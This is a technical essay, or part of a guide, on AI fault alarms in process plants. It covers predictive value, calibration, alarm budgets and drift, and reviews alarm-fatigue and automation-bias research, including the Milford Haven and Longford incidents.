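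The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of fault and normal hours outputs a fault probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. In the plant, the odds of a fault before any evidence are 4 to 8,756 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 × 4 ÷ 8,756, or about 0.004 to 1. That is a probability of about 0.4%, well below the action threshold. This correction works only if the original probability was right for the training data and the plant differs from that data only in its mix of fault and normal hours.

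Even a carefully calculated probability may not measure what the operator needs to know. Satellite controllers use a "collision probability" to decide whether to move a spacecraft. According to *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025), this is the probability that a noisy estimate of the distance between two objects will fall below a limit, but controllers need to know whether the true distance will. When the estimate is very uncertain, controllers who follow the usual rules for this number can miss dangerous approaches.

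### Calibrating the score on plant data

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives a probability of 70% on many occasions, the event should follow on about 70% of them. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) distinguishes this from *calibration-in-the-large*, which requires only that the average predicted probability equal the overall event rate. A model that gave every hour at the reactor the overall event rate of 0.046% would pass this weaker test, but it could not warn operators because its prediction would never change.

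A *reliability diagram* is the usual way to check calibration. The engineer groups past predictions with similar stated probabilities, then plots each group's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its predictions that came true on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. If 20 alarms had scores near 70% and 6 were real, their point is at 30% on the vertical axis, below the diagonal, and the model is overconfident in that range.

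Recalibration replaces each score with a frequency estimated from past data. *Platt scaling* fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. *Isotonic regression* fits a series of rising steps, so it can follow more shapes but needs more data. Both should use data held back from training, with faults as rare as in the plant. When a model chooses among several causes, recalibration can also change which cause ranks first. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) therefore reports how often the top choice changed.

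Evidence is mixed on whether recalibration can repair a model trained on artificially balanced data. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), one step of Platt scaling or isotonic regression brought calibration error back to about its original level in every case measured. Those tests used five public data sets, none from a control room. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration did not always repair the damage, and models trained without any correction for rarity were at least as well calibrated. It seems safer to leave the proportions alone, or to give errors on the rare class more weight during training. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, that weighting raised the average gap between stated and observed probabilities only from 0.052 to 0.058.

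Calibration describes groups of predictions. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that a well-calibrated model can give 70% to both an easy case and a hard one, and that the percentage alone doesn't distinguish them. An operator who sees 70% therefore also needs to know whether the training data covered the current product.

### Too few faults

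At 4 failures a year, the reactor will take more than twelve years to have the 50 faults for a reliability diagram, and the pump, the product and the model will all have changed by then. Plants can also use faults recorded on similar units or simulate them. These faults help estimate the hit rate, but the base rate has to come from the plant's own maintenance and operating records.

When the inputs are uncertain, the team can calculate a range for the PPV. If failures occur between 2 and 8 times a year and the hit rate is between 0.7 and 0.95, the PPV of the original model is between about 3% and 15%. Showing the operator "8%" as an exact figure would therefore be misleading. But every value in the range is above the 2% action threshold, so the advice to act is the same whichever value is correct. The section on alarm histories covers what a plant can learn from a handful of its own alarms.

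Normal hours are much easier to collect than faults, so the false alarm rate is the number a plant can best measure for itself, though showing that the rate is low still takes a lot of data. In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, Deng (2026) calculated that with 150 normal samples in automatic visual inspection, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate is at or below 1.98%. A claim of 1% takes at least 299 samples. These figures follow from setting the alarm threshold at the highest score among *n* normal samples and requiring (1 − *f*)^*n* to be no more than 0.05, where *f* is the false alarm rate. By the same rule, the reactor team needs 598 normal hours to support a rate of 0.5% and 5,990 hours, about eight months, to support 0.05%. The rule assumes independent samples, but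 successive hours in a plant resemble each other, so the team will need more hours than these.

### Setting an alarm budget

The plant can choose how many false alarms it will tolerate, called the alarm budget, and set the model's alarm threshold to match. Catching a real failure saves 50 times what a needless load reduction costs. With 3.8 hits a year, the budget therefore has an upper limit of 3.8 × 50 = 190 false alarms a year, beyond which acting on every alarm costs more than it saves. The operators' workload and patience may require a much lower limit.

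To convert a budget into a false alarm rate, the engineer must know how often the model makes a decision. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) gives the conversion for a detector that decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 3 false alarms a day, and 1% produces about 29. At 0.1%, the detector would produce about 1,050 false alarms a year, far more than the reactor's limit of 190, although the rate looks stricter than the 0.5% per hour in the original example. Staying within that limit would require a rate of about 0.018%. The operator may hear fewer separate alarms because one brief upset can span several consecutive decisions, so the plant should count alarms as the operator receives them.

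Small samples can also make the conversion misleading. *Evidence of Absence* (2026), which describes a system that uses sound to warn of hidden road hazards, reports 58 false alarms an hour at a nominal rate of 1%. Its hazard-free recordings totaled about six minutes, so the hourly figure is based on about six actual alarms.

Blakely used the 0.1% budget to compare 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process with 53 measured and control signals and a real liquid-sodium test loop with 143. The detectors ranged from long-established statistical methods to neural networks, and each trained on normal records from the process it monitored. Blakely then altered copies of those records to represent deliberate interference, using the same method for both processes, and measured the share of altered 30-second samples that each detector flagged.

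On the simulator, the best classical statistical detector flagged every altered sample for six of seven kinds of disturbance, and the better neural network flagged at least 89% for two. On the real plant, the best classical detector flagged every altered sample for seven of nine kinds, but only 6% for one and none for another. The neural networks flagged more than 10% of altered samples for only four of the nine. Detectors that did better on the simulator also tended to do better on the plant, though Blakely does not claim this link is statistically significant. An ordinary fixed-limit alarm raised no false alarms, but it flagged almost nothing at the moderate severity used for these results.

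A plant should therefore not put a hit rate from a simulator into the PPV formula. It should also be cautious with Blakely's rates for the real plant. The disturbances were artificial, and Blakely set the thresholds on the same data that trained the detectors, so false alarms could be more frequent on new data. The plant was steady, with no startups or shutdowns, in 96.4% of its labelled operating periods. Blakely expects that neural networks might do better in a plant that changes state often, but could not test this.

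### When the probabilities go out of date

A correctly calculated PPV can later become wrong, even if the model stays the same, because of *drift*, a change in the plant or its data that breaks the relationship the model learned. Suppose a technician replaces the reactor's flow sensor and the new one reads slightly lower. The model receives readings that resemble those from failing cooling, and its false alarm rate rises from 0.05% to 0.5%. The PPV falls from 46% to 8%, but a display that uses a stored figure still shows 46%.

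Successful maintenance can also lower the PPV. If a new pump halves the number of cooling failures to 2 a year, the PPV of the better model falls from 46% to about 30%, because false alarms continue at the same rate. A change of product or feed rate can alter the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate at once.

Statistical checks can detect such changes, but they raise false alarms of their own. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) proposes a control chart that adds up small differences between predictions and outcomes until they signal a loss of calibration. A plant with 4 failures a year collects those outcomes slowly. Other methods look only for changes in the incoming data. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), several of five such methods raised frequent alarms when nothing had changed, and one did so almost constantly on batches of fewer than about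 200 samples. Repeated testing adds more false alarms, so an engineer who tests calibration every day at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 18 a year from a stable model. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) offers a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring runs.

Maintenance and product changes, unlike slow drift, appear in the plant's records, so engineers can identify them without waiting for a statistical test. After such a change, they should stop displaying the probability until they have checked the model on new data. Rebuilding the evidence for a false alarm rate of 0.05% from scratch would take another eight months of normal operation, so a plant that changes products every few weeks may never be able to support such a precise figure.

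## How operators come to ignore alarms

Acting on every cooling alarm at the reactor would gain the plant about £61,000 per alarm, even though only 8% of the alarms are real. But an operator who has heard a long run of false alarms may respond slowly to the next one, or not at all. Engineers usually call this alarm fatigue, but the term covers four different problems, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

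All four seem to have been at work during one cruise ship's departure, described in *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) by Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships. The watchkeeper silenced 34 of the 42 alarms observed because they were repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The ship's system recorded 106 alarms in the same period. The watchkeeper had overlooked some of the other 64 because several alarms came at once, and had silenced others without acknowledging them, which stopped them from sounding again.

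### Four reasons for a missing response

*Learned distrust* causes the cry-wolf effect. After an operator has found an alarm to be false many times, they expect it to be false the next time too, and respond late or not at all. An operator can lose trust in a single alarm while still trusting others.

*Overload* is a shortage of time. Even an operator who believes every alarm cannot assess several a minute. Each alarm also takes up time after the operator has handled it. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, notes that a pilot who only checks whether an alert is true must then find their place again in the task they left.

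*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal, and it can happen even when the signal is true. If a tank level hovers at its limit and triggers the same alarm 40 times in an hour, the operator may end up pressing the acknowledge button without taking in the message.

*Reasonable neglect* means ignoring an alarm because it needs no action. A low-pressure alarm that sounds every time the crew stops a pump is accurate, but the operator is right to ignore it. The oil and gas producers' association IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024) lists failure to separate alarms from status changes among the main weaknesses of alarm systems. Ignoring an alarm becomes dangerous when the same alarm also signals a real fault.

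The last problem seems to have mattered at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions on 25 September 1998 killed two people and injured eight. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came at 300 to 400 a day, or 13 to 17 an hour. That rate is only a little above the ISA-18.2 maximum of 12 an hour. But Human Reliability adds that the plant habitually ran beyond its alarm limits. When a plant normally runs past a limit, the alarm at that limit no longer signals a change.

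Engineers can often separate the four problems in plant records, because each should leave a different pattern:

| Problem | Pattern in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Slow or missing responses to one often-false alarm, even in quiet hours | Raise its PPV, or give the operator a quick way to check it |
| Overload | Slow responses to all alarms, including trusted ones, when many arrive together | Cut the number that arrive in an upset, or add staff |
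| Habituation | Responses that fade during a run of repeats and recover after a quiet spell | Repair the sensor or valve, or add a delay or deadband |
| Reasonable neglect | Prompt acknowledgement of a real condition, with no action and no harm afterwards | Remove the alarm, make it a notice, or limit it to the plant states in which it matters |

An alarm log shows when an alarm sounded and when someone acknowledged it, but not what the operator did next. To find out whether operators are ignoring alarms, engineers also need the record of valve movements and other control actions, and the maintenance records that show whether the fault was real. They should still ask the operators, since a log cannot show why somebody did nothing.

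Fixing the wrong cause of ignored alarms wastes effort. A more accurate model does not help an operator who has no time to read its alarms. A louder tone may overcome habituation for a while, but it makes overload worse.

### False alarms in the laboratory

The experimental evidence is strongest for learned distrust. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) gave people a laboratory tracking task and interrupted it with warnings whose PPV varied. Bonuses and penalties rewarded accurate tracking and quick responses to warnings, so participants were worse off if they turned away from the tracking for a false warning.

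Participants responded quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middle-to-low values, their response times split into a quick group and a slow group, so an average would describe few of the actual responses. Getty and colleagues concluded that the participants' strategies were essentially optimal for the experiment's rewards.

A slow response to a doubtful alarm can therefore be a sensible choice. Whether it is sensible in a control room depends on the operator's own gains and losses, which may differ from the plant's. At the reactor, a needless load reduction costs £20,000, which everyone can see in the production figures, but a shutdown that the operator prevented does not appear there. An operator who is held responsible for needless reductions but gets no credit for preventing shutdowns has good reason to wait, even though waiting is expensive for the plant,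 and better information on the display would not remove that reason.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 undergraduates do a demanding manual task while alarms sounded. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or none.

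If the operator can't tell one alarm from another, matching is a poor strategy. Suppose the operator acts on a share *r* of all alarms, picked at random. With the symbols from the previous section, the average gain per alarm is:

*r* × (*p* × C_m − (1 − *p*) × C_f)

The term in brackets doesn't depend on *r*, so the operator does best by acting on every alarm if it is positive and on none if it is negative. At the reactor it is positive. An operator who matched the PPV by acting on 8% of alarms would respond to about 4 of the 48 a year and catch, on average, 0.3 of the 3.8 real failures the model warns of. The plant would lose about £2.7 million a year compared with acting on every alarm.

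The calculation changes if the operator can check alarms quickly, because they can then pick out the ones most likely to be real. The section on showing where an alarm came from covers experiments in which participants could do this.

Researchers disagree about how false alarms affect the operator's other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned of conflicting traffic. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with the alerts less and tracked better. But Colcombe, who studied the same kind of display in four experiments, reports more tracking errors and worse memory performance at higher false alarm rates. One possible explanation is that an alarm barely disrupts other work once a person has learned to ignore it completely, but keeps interrupting a person who still looks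 up each time.

### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Evidence from working controllers is more reassuring. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, used recorded radar tracks to examine 495 alerts warning that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Overall, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. If false alerts taught controllers to distrust alerts in general, controllers in the centres with the most false alerts should have missed more of the true ones or responded to them later.

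Air traffic control centres with more false alerts also left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded later. Controllers had often turned an aircraft before the alert sounded. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers five facilities and also reports no association between a higher share of false alerts and more aircraft coming too close to each other.

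The most likely explanation is that controllers did not depend on the alert. They watch the traffic continuously and can compare an alert with what they see, so they can dismiss false alerts and still recognise true ones. Keeping aircraft apart is also their main job, whereas the alarms in the laboratory interrupted a different task. One finding by Wickens and colleagues supports this explanation. When a conflict was hard to visualise from the aircraft's paths, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with the alerts they received.

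The alerts were also fairly accurate for rare-event warnings. Even where false alerts were most common, about 42% of alerts were true, compared with 25% in the worst condition that Bliss and colleagues tested and 8% at the reactor. The study therefore provides little evidence about alarms that are nearly always false. A comparison of five facilities could also miss a modest effect.

Other researchers were less satisfied with American air traffic alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based this estimate partly on how many alerts got a response and when. A true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could therefore look like a nuisance, so the estimate can't show whether controllers ignored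 true alerts. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert algorithms, while Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, recommended changing both the algorithms and how alerts are presented. These positions are partly compatible, since an alert can waste a controller's attention without making them miss the next real conflict.

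A process operator responding to an AI alarm is usually in a weaker position than these controllers. The reactor temperature is still normal when the alarm sounds, so the alarm resembles the conflicts that controllers found hard to visualise. The operator can respond as the controllers did only if the display shows the evidence already available, such as the fall in heat removed by the cooling water.

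Distrust might also spread from one alarm to another. Diack and colleagues found that nearly all the conflict alerts in a West African system were false. They warn that frequent false alerts could lead controllers to disregard other alarms with the same sound, though they did not test this. Still, giving AI alarms their own sound is a small change and may help operators keep responding to the fixed-limit alarms.

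### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual benchmarks for overload come from the standards and from EEMUA's alarm guide, Publication 191. ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 both treat an average of about 6 alarms an hour per operator as acceptable and 12 as the maximum. EEMUA also recommends about 6 an hour, or one every ten minutes. For upsets, IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics* combines ISA's and EEMUA's definitions of an alarm flood, which begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

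EEMUA's guide grew out of a study of British plants for HSE in the 1990s, and these figures reflect how long a person needs to notice an alarm, understand it and respond. An operator's performance is unlikely to drop suddenly at the thirteenth alarm in an hour, and the right limit for a particular console depends on how long its alarms take to handle.

Alarm rates in plants have often been far above the benchmarks. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) cites an HSE survey from 2000 that found an average of about 5 alarms every ten minutes, and infers that very few sites would meet EEMUA's recommendation.

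An average alarm rate can also hide a burst of alarms. A console with 144 alarms in a day averages 6 an hour, even if 100 of them arrive during one ten-minute upset. Human Reliability warns against relying on the average alone, both for this reason and because it leaves out *standing alarms*, which the operator has acknowledged but which remain active. A long list of standing alarms makes a new one harder to spot.

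### Eleven ships

Some of the best recent measurements are in Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (January 2026), which covers more than 40 million alarm-related events on 11 working ships over more than 2,000 days. The count evidently includes much besides new alarms, because it works out at over 800 events an hour, while one of the busiest ships averaged 105 alarms an hour.

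Marine Link's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) gives the study's benchmark as under 30 alarms an hour, and fewer than half the ships met it. The benchmark is lenient, at five times the rate that ISA-18.2 considers very likely acceptable. The highest peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, or nearly eight a second, which is too fast for anyone to read.

On the ship with 105 alarms an hour, the engineering officers estimated 22. They may have stopped noticing most of the alarms, or may have counted only those they dealt with. Either way, a plant should not rely on operators' estimates to measure its alarm load.

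*LR: Incessant Shipboard Alarms Can Be Reduced* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports on crews who considered fewer than 10% of alarms worth acting on. Many silenced alarms without acknowledging them, which stops the repeats but also prevents an alarm from sounding again if the condition gets worse. Some physically bypassed alarm circuits to stop nuisance alarms, which disabled some real alarms too.

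On one large cruise ship, Lloyd's Register started with the ten most frequent alarms, which made up nearly 39% of the alarm load on average across the ships. Working with the crew, it cut alarms by 21% in the first week and later by a further 27%. Marine Link attributes this to ordinary engineering work, such as correcting valve installations, replacing faulty sensors and tuning existing systems. On a second cruise ship, alarms fell by 32% in seven days.

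Alarms on the first ship fell by nearly half, but from a very high level. Lloyd's Register puts the 21% cut at 101,925 alarms over six months, which implies a starting rate of about 110 an hour. After both cuts, the ship would still have had about 60 an hour, twice the study's benchmark. None of these accounts reports whether the crew then responded faster or missed fewer real faults, so the pilot is only indirect evidence that repairs restore attention, though it is good evidence that they reduce the number of alarms.

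### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. For about five hours, operators tried to keep a unit running while liquid built up in a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut. The liquid escaped from the flare system and exploded. HSE's investigators found that two operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. That is 25 a minute, or 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins.

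The alarm priorities did little to help the operators choose among the alarms. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that the system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many were only informative. The system also did not distinguish the safety-critical alarms from the rest. As a result, the operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion.

The alarm flood was only one cause. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the decision to keep running a unit that should have been shut down. The control system showed the closed valve as open, and no screen gave an overview of the process. With a tenth of the alarms, the operators would have had more time to think but would still have seen the wrong valve position. They needed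 a comparison of the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it, which would have shown that something was wrong whatever the valve indicator read.

HSE recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and making safety-critical ones distinguishable from the rest. It also recommended that the plant's ultimate safety not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm. A later research report for HSE concluded that the problems at Texaco were widespread in industry.

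A model trained on flows and levels might have detected the liquid accumulating at Milford Haven hours before the explosion, when the operators could still have used the warning. An alarm from the model in the last 11 minutes would have been added to 275 others.

### Whether AI alarms add to the load

The reactor's original model, with a PPV of 8%, raises only about 48 alarms a year, or roughly one a week. But a site that installs one such model is likely to install more, and 200 of them on one console would add about 1.1 alarms an hour. If each alarm took the operator 9 minutes, they would take up about 10 minutes of every hour, and most would be false. The alarms would also tend to cluster, because a startup or a new feedstock can take many models outside their training data at once.

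Marine Link's *Alarm Fatigue Taskforce Established* (2024) reports that digitalisation has nearly tripled the hourly number of alarms on ships' bridges in open sea in under two decades.

An AI alarm can also reduce the load, if acting on it prevents a later burst of alarms. Let *k* be the number of alarms that a shutdown would set off, and *q* the share of real failures in which the operator's response prevents one. On average, each AI alarm adds one alarm and prevents PPV × *q* × *k* others, so the total falls only if:

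*k* > 1 ÷ (PPV × *q*)

If responding to the AI alarm always prevents the shutdown, a model with a PPV of 8% reduces the total number of alarms only when a shutdown would set off at least 13. For the better model, with a PPV of 46%, the threshold is 3. A reactor shutdown could easily set off more than 13 alarms, so even the poorer model might reduce the yearly count. The alarms it prevents would also have come in a flood, when the operator would have been least able to handle them, while most of the alarms it adds may come in quieter hours. These benefits disappear if operators distrust the AI alarm and ignore it, because they then get both the extra alarms and the flood.

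Engineers can instead use software to sort or suppress existing alarms. Honeywell's *Synopsis* of papers from a 1990s engineering colloquium describes an expert system, a program of hand-written rules, for reducing alarm floods on a blast furnace. But in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues reviewed published attempts and concluded that alarm reduction had worked less well than engineers expected, apparently because it deprived operators of information. The section on arranging the screen discusses how to group and suppress alarms without hiding what the operator needs.

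Lloyd's Register advises engineers to repair the process before changing its alarms, since removing alarms or adjusting their settings can mask the underlying fault. This matters even more with AI, because a model may use data from the same faulty sensor that causes the nuisance alarms. If a filter hides those alarms, nobody replaces the sensor, and the model keeps using its readings.

A plant whose operators already receive more than 12 alarms an hour should address its ten most frequent alarms before any general rollout of AI alarms. If it needs one AI alarm sooner, that alarm should warn of an event that would set off a large burst of other alarms, and it should come early enough for the operator to prevent the event.

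## How operators come to trust alarms, and silence, too much

An AI alarm that proves right month after month leads operators to trust it too much, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. They may act on a false alarm without checking it, or miss a real failure because no alarm sounded. Information shown with an alarm can help operators with a false alarm, but not with a failure that triggers no alarm.

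### Two ways to trust too much

Psychologists call acting on a false alarm an *error of commission* and missing an event during silence an *error of omission*. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice or its absence instead of looking for evidence oneself, can lead to either error. *Complacency*, a related term, is checking an automatic system less than its performance justifies. Researchers do not all distinguish the two terms the same way. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice.

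Acting on an alarm without checking it can be reasonable. With the better reactor model, whose positive predictive value (PPV) is 46%, the expected loss is lower if the operator reduces the load without checking first. Not checking the trends while the alarm is silent can be just as reasonable. The original model misses only 5% of cooling failures, so the chance that the cooling is failing in any silent hour is about 0.002%.

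Overtrust begins when an operator carries the habit of relying on the system into a situation where it doesn't fit. For example, the operator may open a supply valve on the system's advice when the pipe is leaking, or take comfort from silence after the model has lost its data. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) refers to operators' "apparent over-reliance". The word "apparent" is fair, since an operator who failed to react may have been busy elsewhere or had no way to see the failure.

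### How the habit forms

At the reactor, the original model produces about 44 false alarms a year and misses one failure every five years. If five crews share the work around the clock, each crew has about nine false alarms a year and one miss every 25 years, so operators learn a lot about false alarms from experience but almost nothing about misses. They may not even recognise a miss, because the 85°C alarm still sounds, they deal with it as they always have, and nobody points out that the model should have warned them several minutes earlier.

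Operators are less likely to check automation when they have other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it, so a plant can't expect to prevent it by telling operators to be more careful. But the effect of workload may depend on the task. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, quotes an earlier observation that people let a computer make most of the assignments when work was light, but often overrode it when work was heavy.

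Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators the hard cases, which call for more skill than normal operation, but gives them less practice. Physical skills fade without use, and knowledge of how the process behaves becomes harder to recall. She suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

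Operators also need time to build an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to learn what the process was doing. An operator who has relied on the model to monitor the reactor has 12 minutes to form that picture and act on it.

The last cause of excessive trust is unclear responsibility. An operator may assume that the engineers would have noticed if the model had stopped working, while the engineers assume that the control room would have told them. Bainbridge compares a computer whose tasks are unclear to a human team that has never settled who does what. Adding a second person does not reliably prevent excessive trust, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

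*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies and does not measure how fast operators lose their skills or stop checking. Its claim about monitoring draws on laboratory research into vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. It seems reasonable to expect the same of an operator watching for a failure that happens four times a year.

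### Comparing false alarms with misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the two kinds of system error directly. Each of the 32 undergraduate participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge, and pressed a key when the reading left the permitted range. The experimenters deliberately made the gauge hard to read, and the permitted range changed every 30 seconds.

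One group had no help. In the other three, a computer voice warned of gauge failures. One group's aid was always correct, while the other two aids were correct in 60% of their judgements, one making only false alarms and the other only misses. The experimenters told participants which kind of error to expect. Each person completed 80 test trials, half with a failure, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the response was correct.

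| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits / false alarms / misses / correct rejections | – | 40 / 0 / 0 / 40 | 40 / 32 / 0 / 8 | 8 / 0 / 32 / 40 |
| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Seconds to report a failure (after a true alarm, where there was an aid) | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
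| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Share of the aid's errors that participants went along with | – | – | 35% | 5% |

False alarms hurt performance on the gauge task more than missed failures did. Participants whose aid gave false alarms did worse than those with no aid, apparently because they double-checked each alarm and still accepted a third of the false ones. Participants whose aid missed failures did not differ reliably from those with no aid, and they responded to the few alarms they got as quickly as people with a perfect aid.

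The experiment also tested whether false alarms reduce reliance. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the voice alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues measured joystick errors in the seconds before any failure or alarm. The errors averaged 243 in the group with false alarms, 182 in the group with misses, and 131 or less in the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance, but the group with false alarms clearly did worse than the group with the perfect aid, apparently because its members watched the gauge during silence even though they didn't need to.

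Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. False alarms may lower people's trust in the whole system because they are obvious at once, while misses may go unnoticed. The number of alarms in that group, 72, may also have disrupted the joystick task. Or participants may have looked at the gauge in advance so they would be ready to judge the next alarm.

These results apply only partly to a control room. The participants caught 95% of the aid's misses, but the aid missed 32 of 40 failures and they knew it would miss some. This shows that people can guard against frequent, expected misses, but it gives little evidence about an operator whose system misses one failure in five years. The experiment also gave the two tasks equal priority, whereas a missed failure at the reactor costs 50 times as much as a needless load reduction. The results therefore don't justify accepting more misses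 at a plant to reduce false alarms.

### Whether compliance and reliance are independent

Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance, implied that the two might be independent, with false alarms affecting only compliance and misses only reliance. The joystick results are evidence against this, at least for false alarms, as are the eye movements that Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze toward the raw readings and away from their other tasks, although the experiment was too small to settle the matter.

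The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* seem to contradict this, since they tracked better when false alerts became more common, but the two experiments changed different things. Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alert threshold, which raised false alerts from 10 to 16 in 80 cases and cut misses from 10 to 4. The NPV rose from 71% to 82%, so the pilots had better reason to rely on silence and more attention to spare for flying. In the joystick experiment, the false alarms brought no such benefit because the perfect aid had no misses to remove.

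The strongest support for independence comes from *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation (Schuler, 2024). In its experiment, 125 people did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them search images for threats, and they could inspect the images themselves. Over time, participants adjusted their responses to alarms according to the PPV and, separately, their responses to silence according to the NPV.

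The disagreement remains open, and Dixon and colleagues caution that their data don't rule out a single process, such as general trust, behind both compliance and reliance. A designer can reasonably measure the two separately while expecting false alarms to lower reliance somewhat as well as compliance. In a plant, an operator who keeps checking the cooling trend because the alarm is often false has less time for other work, but may catch a failure that the model misses.

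### The claim that aids below 70% are worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared 16 studies and concluded that a diagnostic aid that is right less than about 70% of the time can be worse than no aid. They included only experiments in which people could see the raw data, knew the aid was imperfect, and could be compared with others working without it. A poor aid can do harm under these conditions because people may keep relying on it. According to Wickens and Colcombe, this may happen with an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when people would do better without it.

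Rein and colleagues point out that this comparison was informal. Their statistical analysis of 12 studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration put the break-even point at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. The interval extends below 50%, so an aid that is wrong more often than right might still do no harm. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* cites a 2013 paper by Rein and colleagues for a figure of 67%, but the width of the interval matters more than the exact number.

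A more serious difficulty is deciding whether to count the times the system correctly stays silent. Reliability here means the share of all the system's judgements that are correct, so it includes these silences. Rein and colleagues found that the reliability of the FAA's Conflict Probe was above their whole interval when they counted all the correct silences, and below it when they counted none. The reactor's original model is right in 99.5% of hours, but the figure falls to 8% if the engineer leaves out the correct silences. A 70% rule would therefore accept the model only if correct silences were counted.

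The PPV avoids this problem, but Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between the benefit of an aid and its PPV, hit rate or false alarm rate. With only 12 studies, they could easily have missed a real link.

Schuler's dissertation also includes a meta-analysis of people's behavior rather than their performance. People were more likely to act on an alarm without checking it when the PPV was higher, and to accept silence without checking when the NPV was higher. They checked more when the aid was worse. This effect may have been stronger during silence, but the difference between alarms and silence fell just short of statistical significance. These results support replacing overall reliability with separate figures for PPV and NPV, but they don't establish a new minimum for either.

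The joystick experiment supports the same conclusion. Both imperfect aids were right 60% of the time, but only the one with false alarms made people worse at detecting failures. A plant should therefore not use 70% as a pass mark for an AI alarm. The action threshold, which weighs the harm of a needless response against the harm of a missed event, is a better guide.

### Why the first failure can be the most dangerous

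Suppose that an operator who watches the reactor's trends without any model catches 60% of cooling failures in time to act on them. Let *h* be the model's hit rate and *c* the share of the model's misses that the operator catches. If the operator responds properly to every alarm, the two together catch:

*h* + (1 − *h*) × *c*

With *h* at 0.95 and *c* at 0.6, that is 98%. If the operator stops watching, *c* falls to zero and the total falls to 95%. The plant misses about one more failure in eight years, a change nobody is likely to notice.

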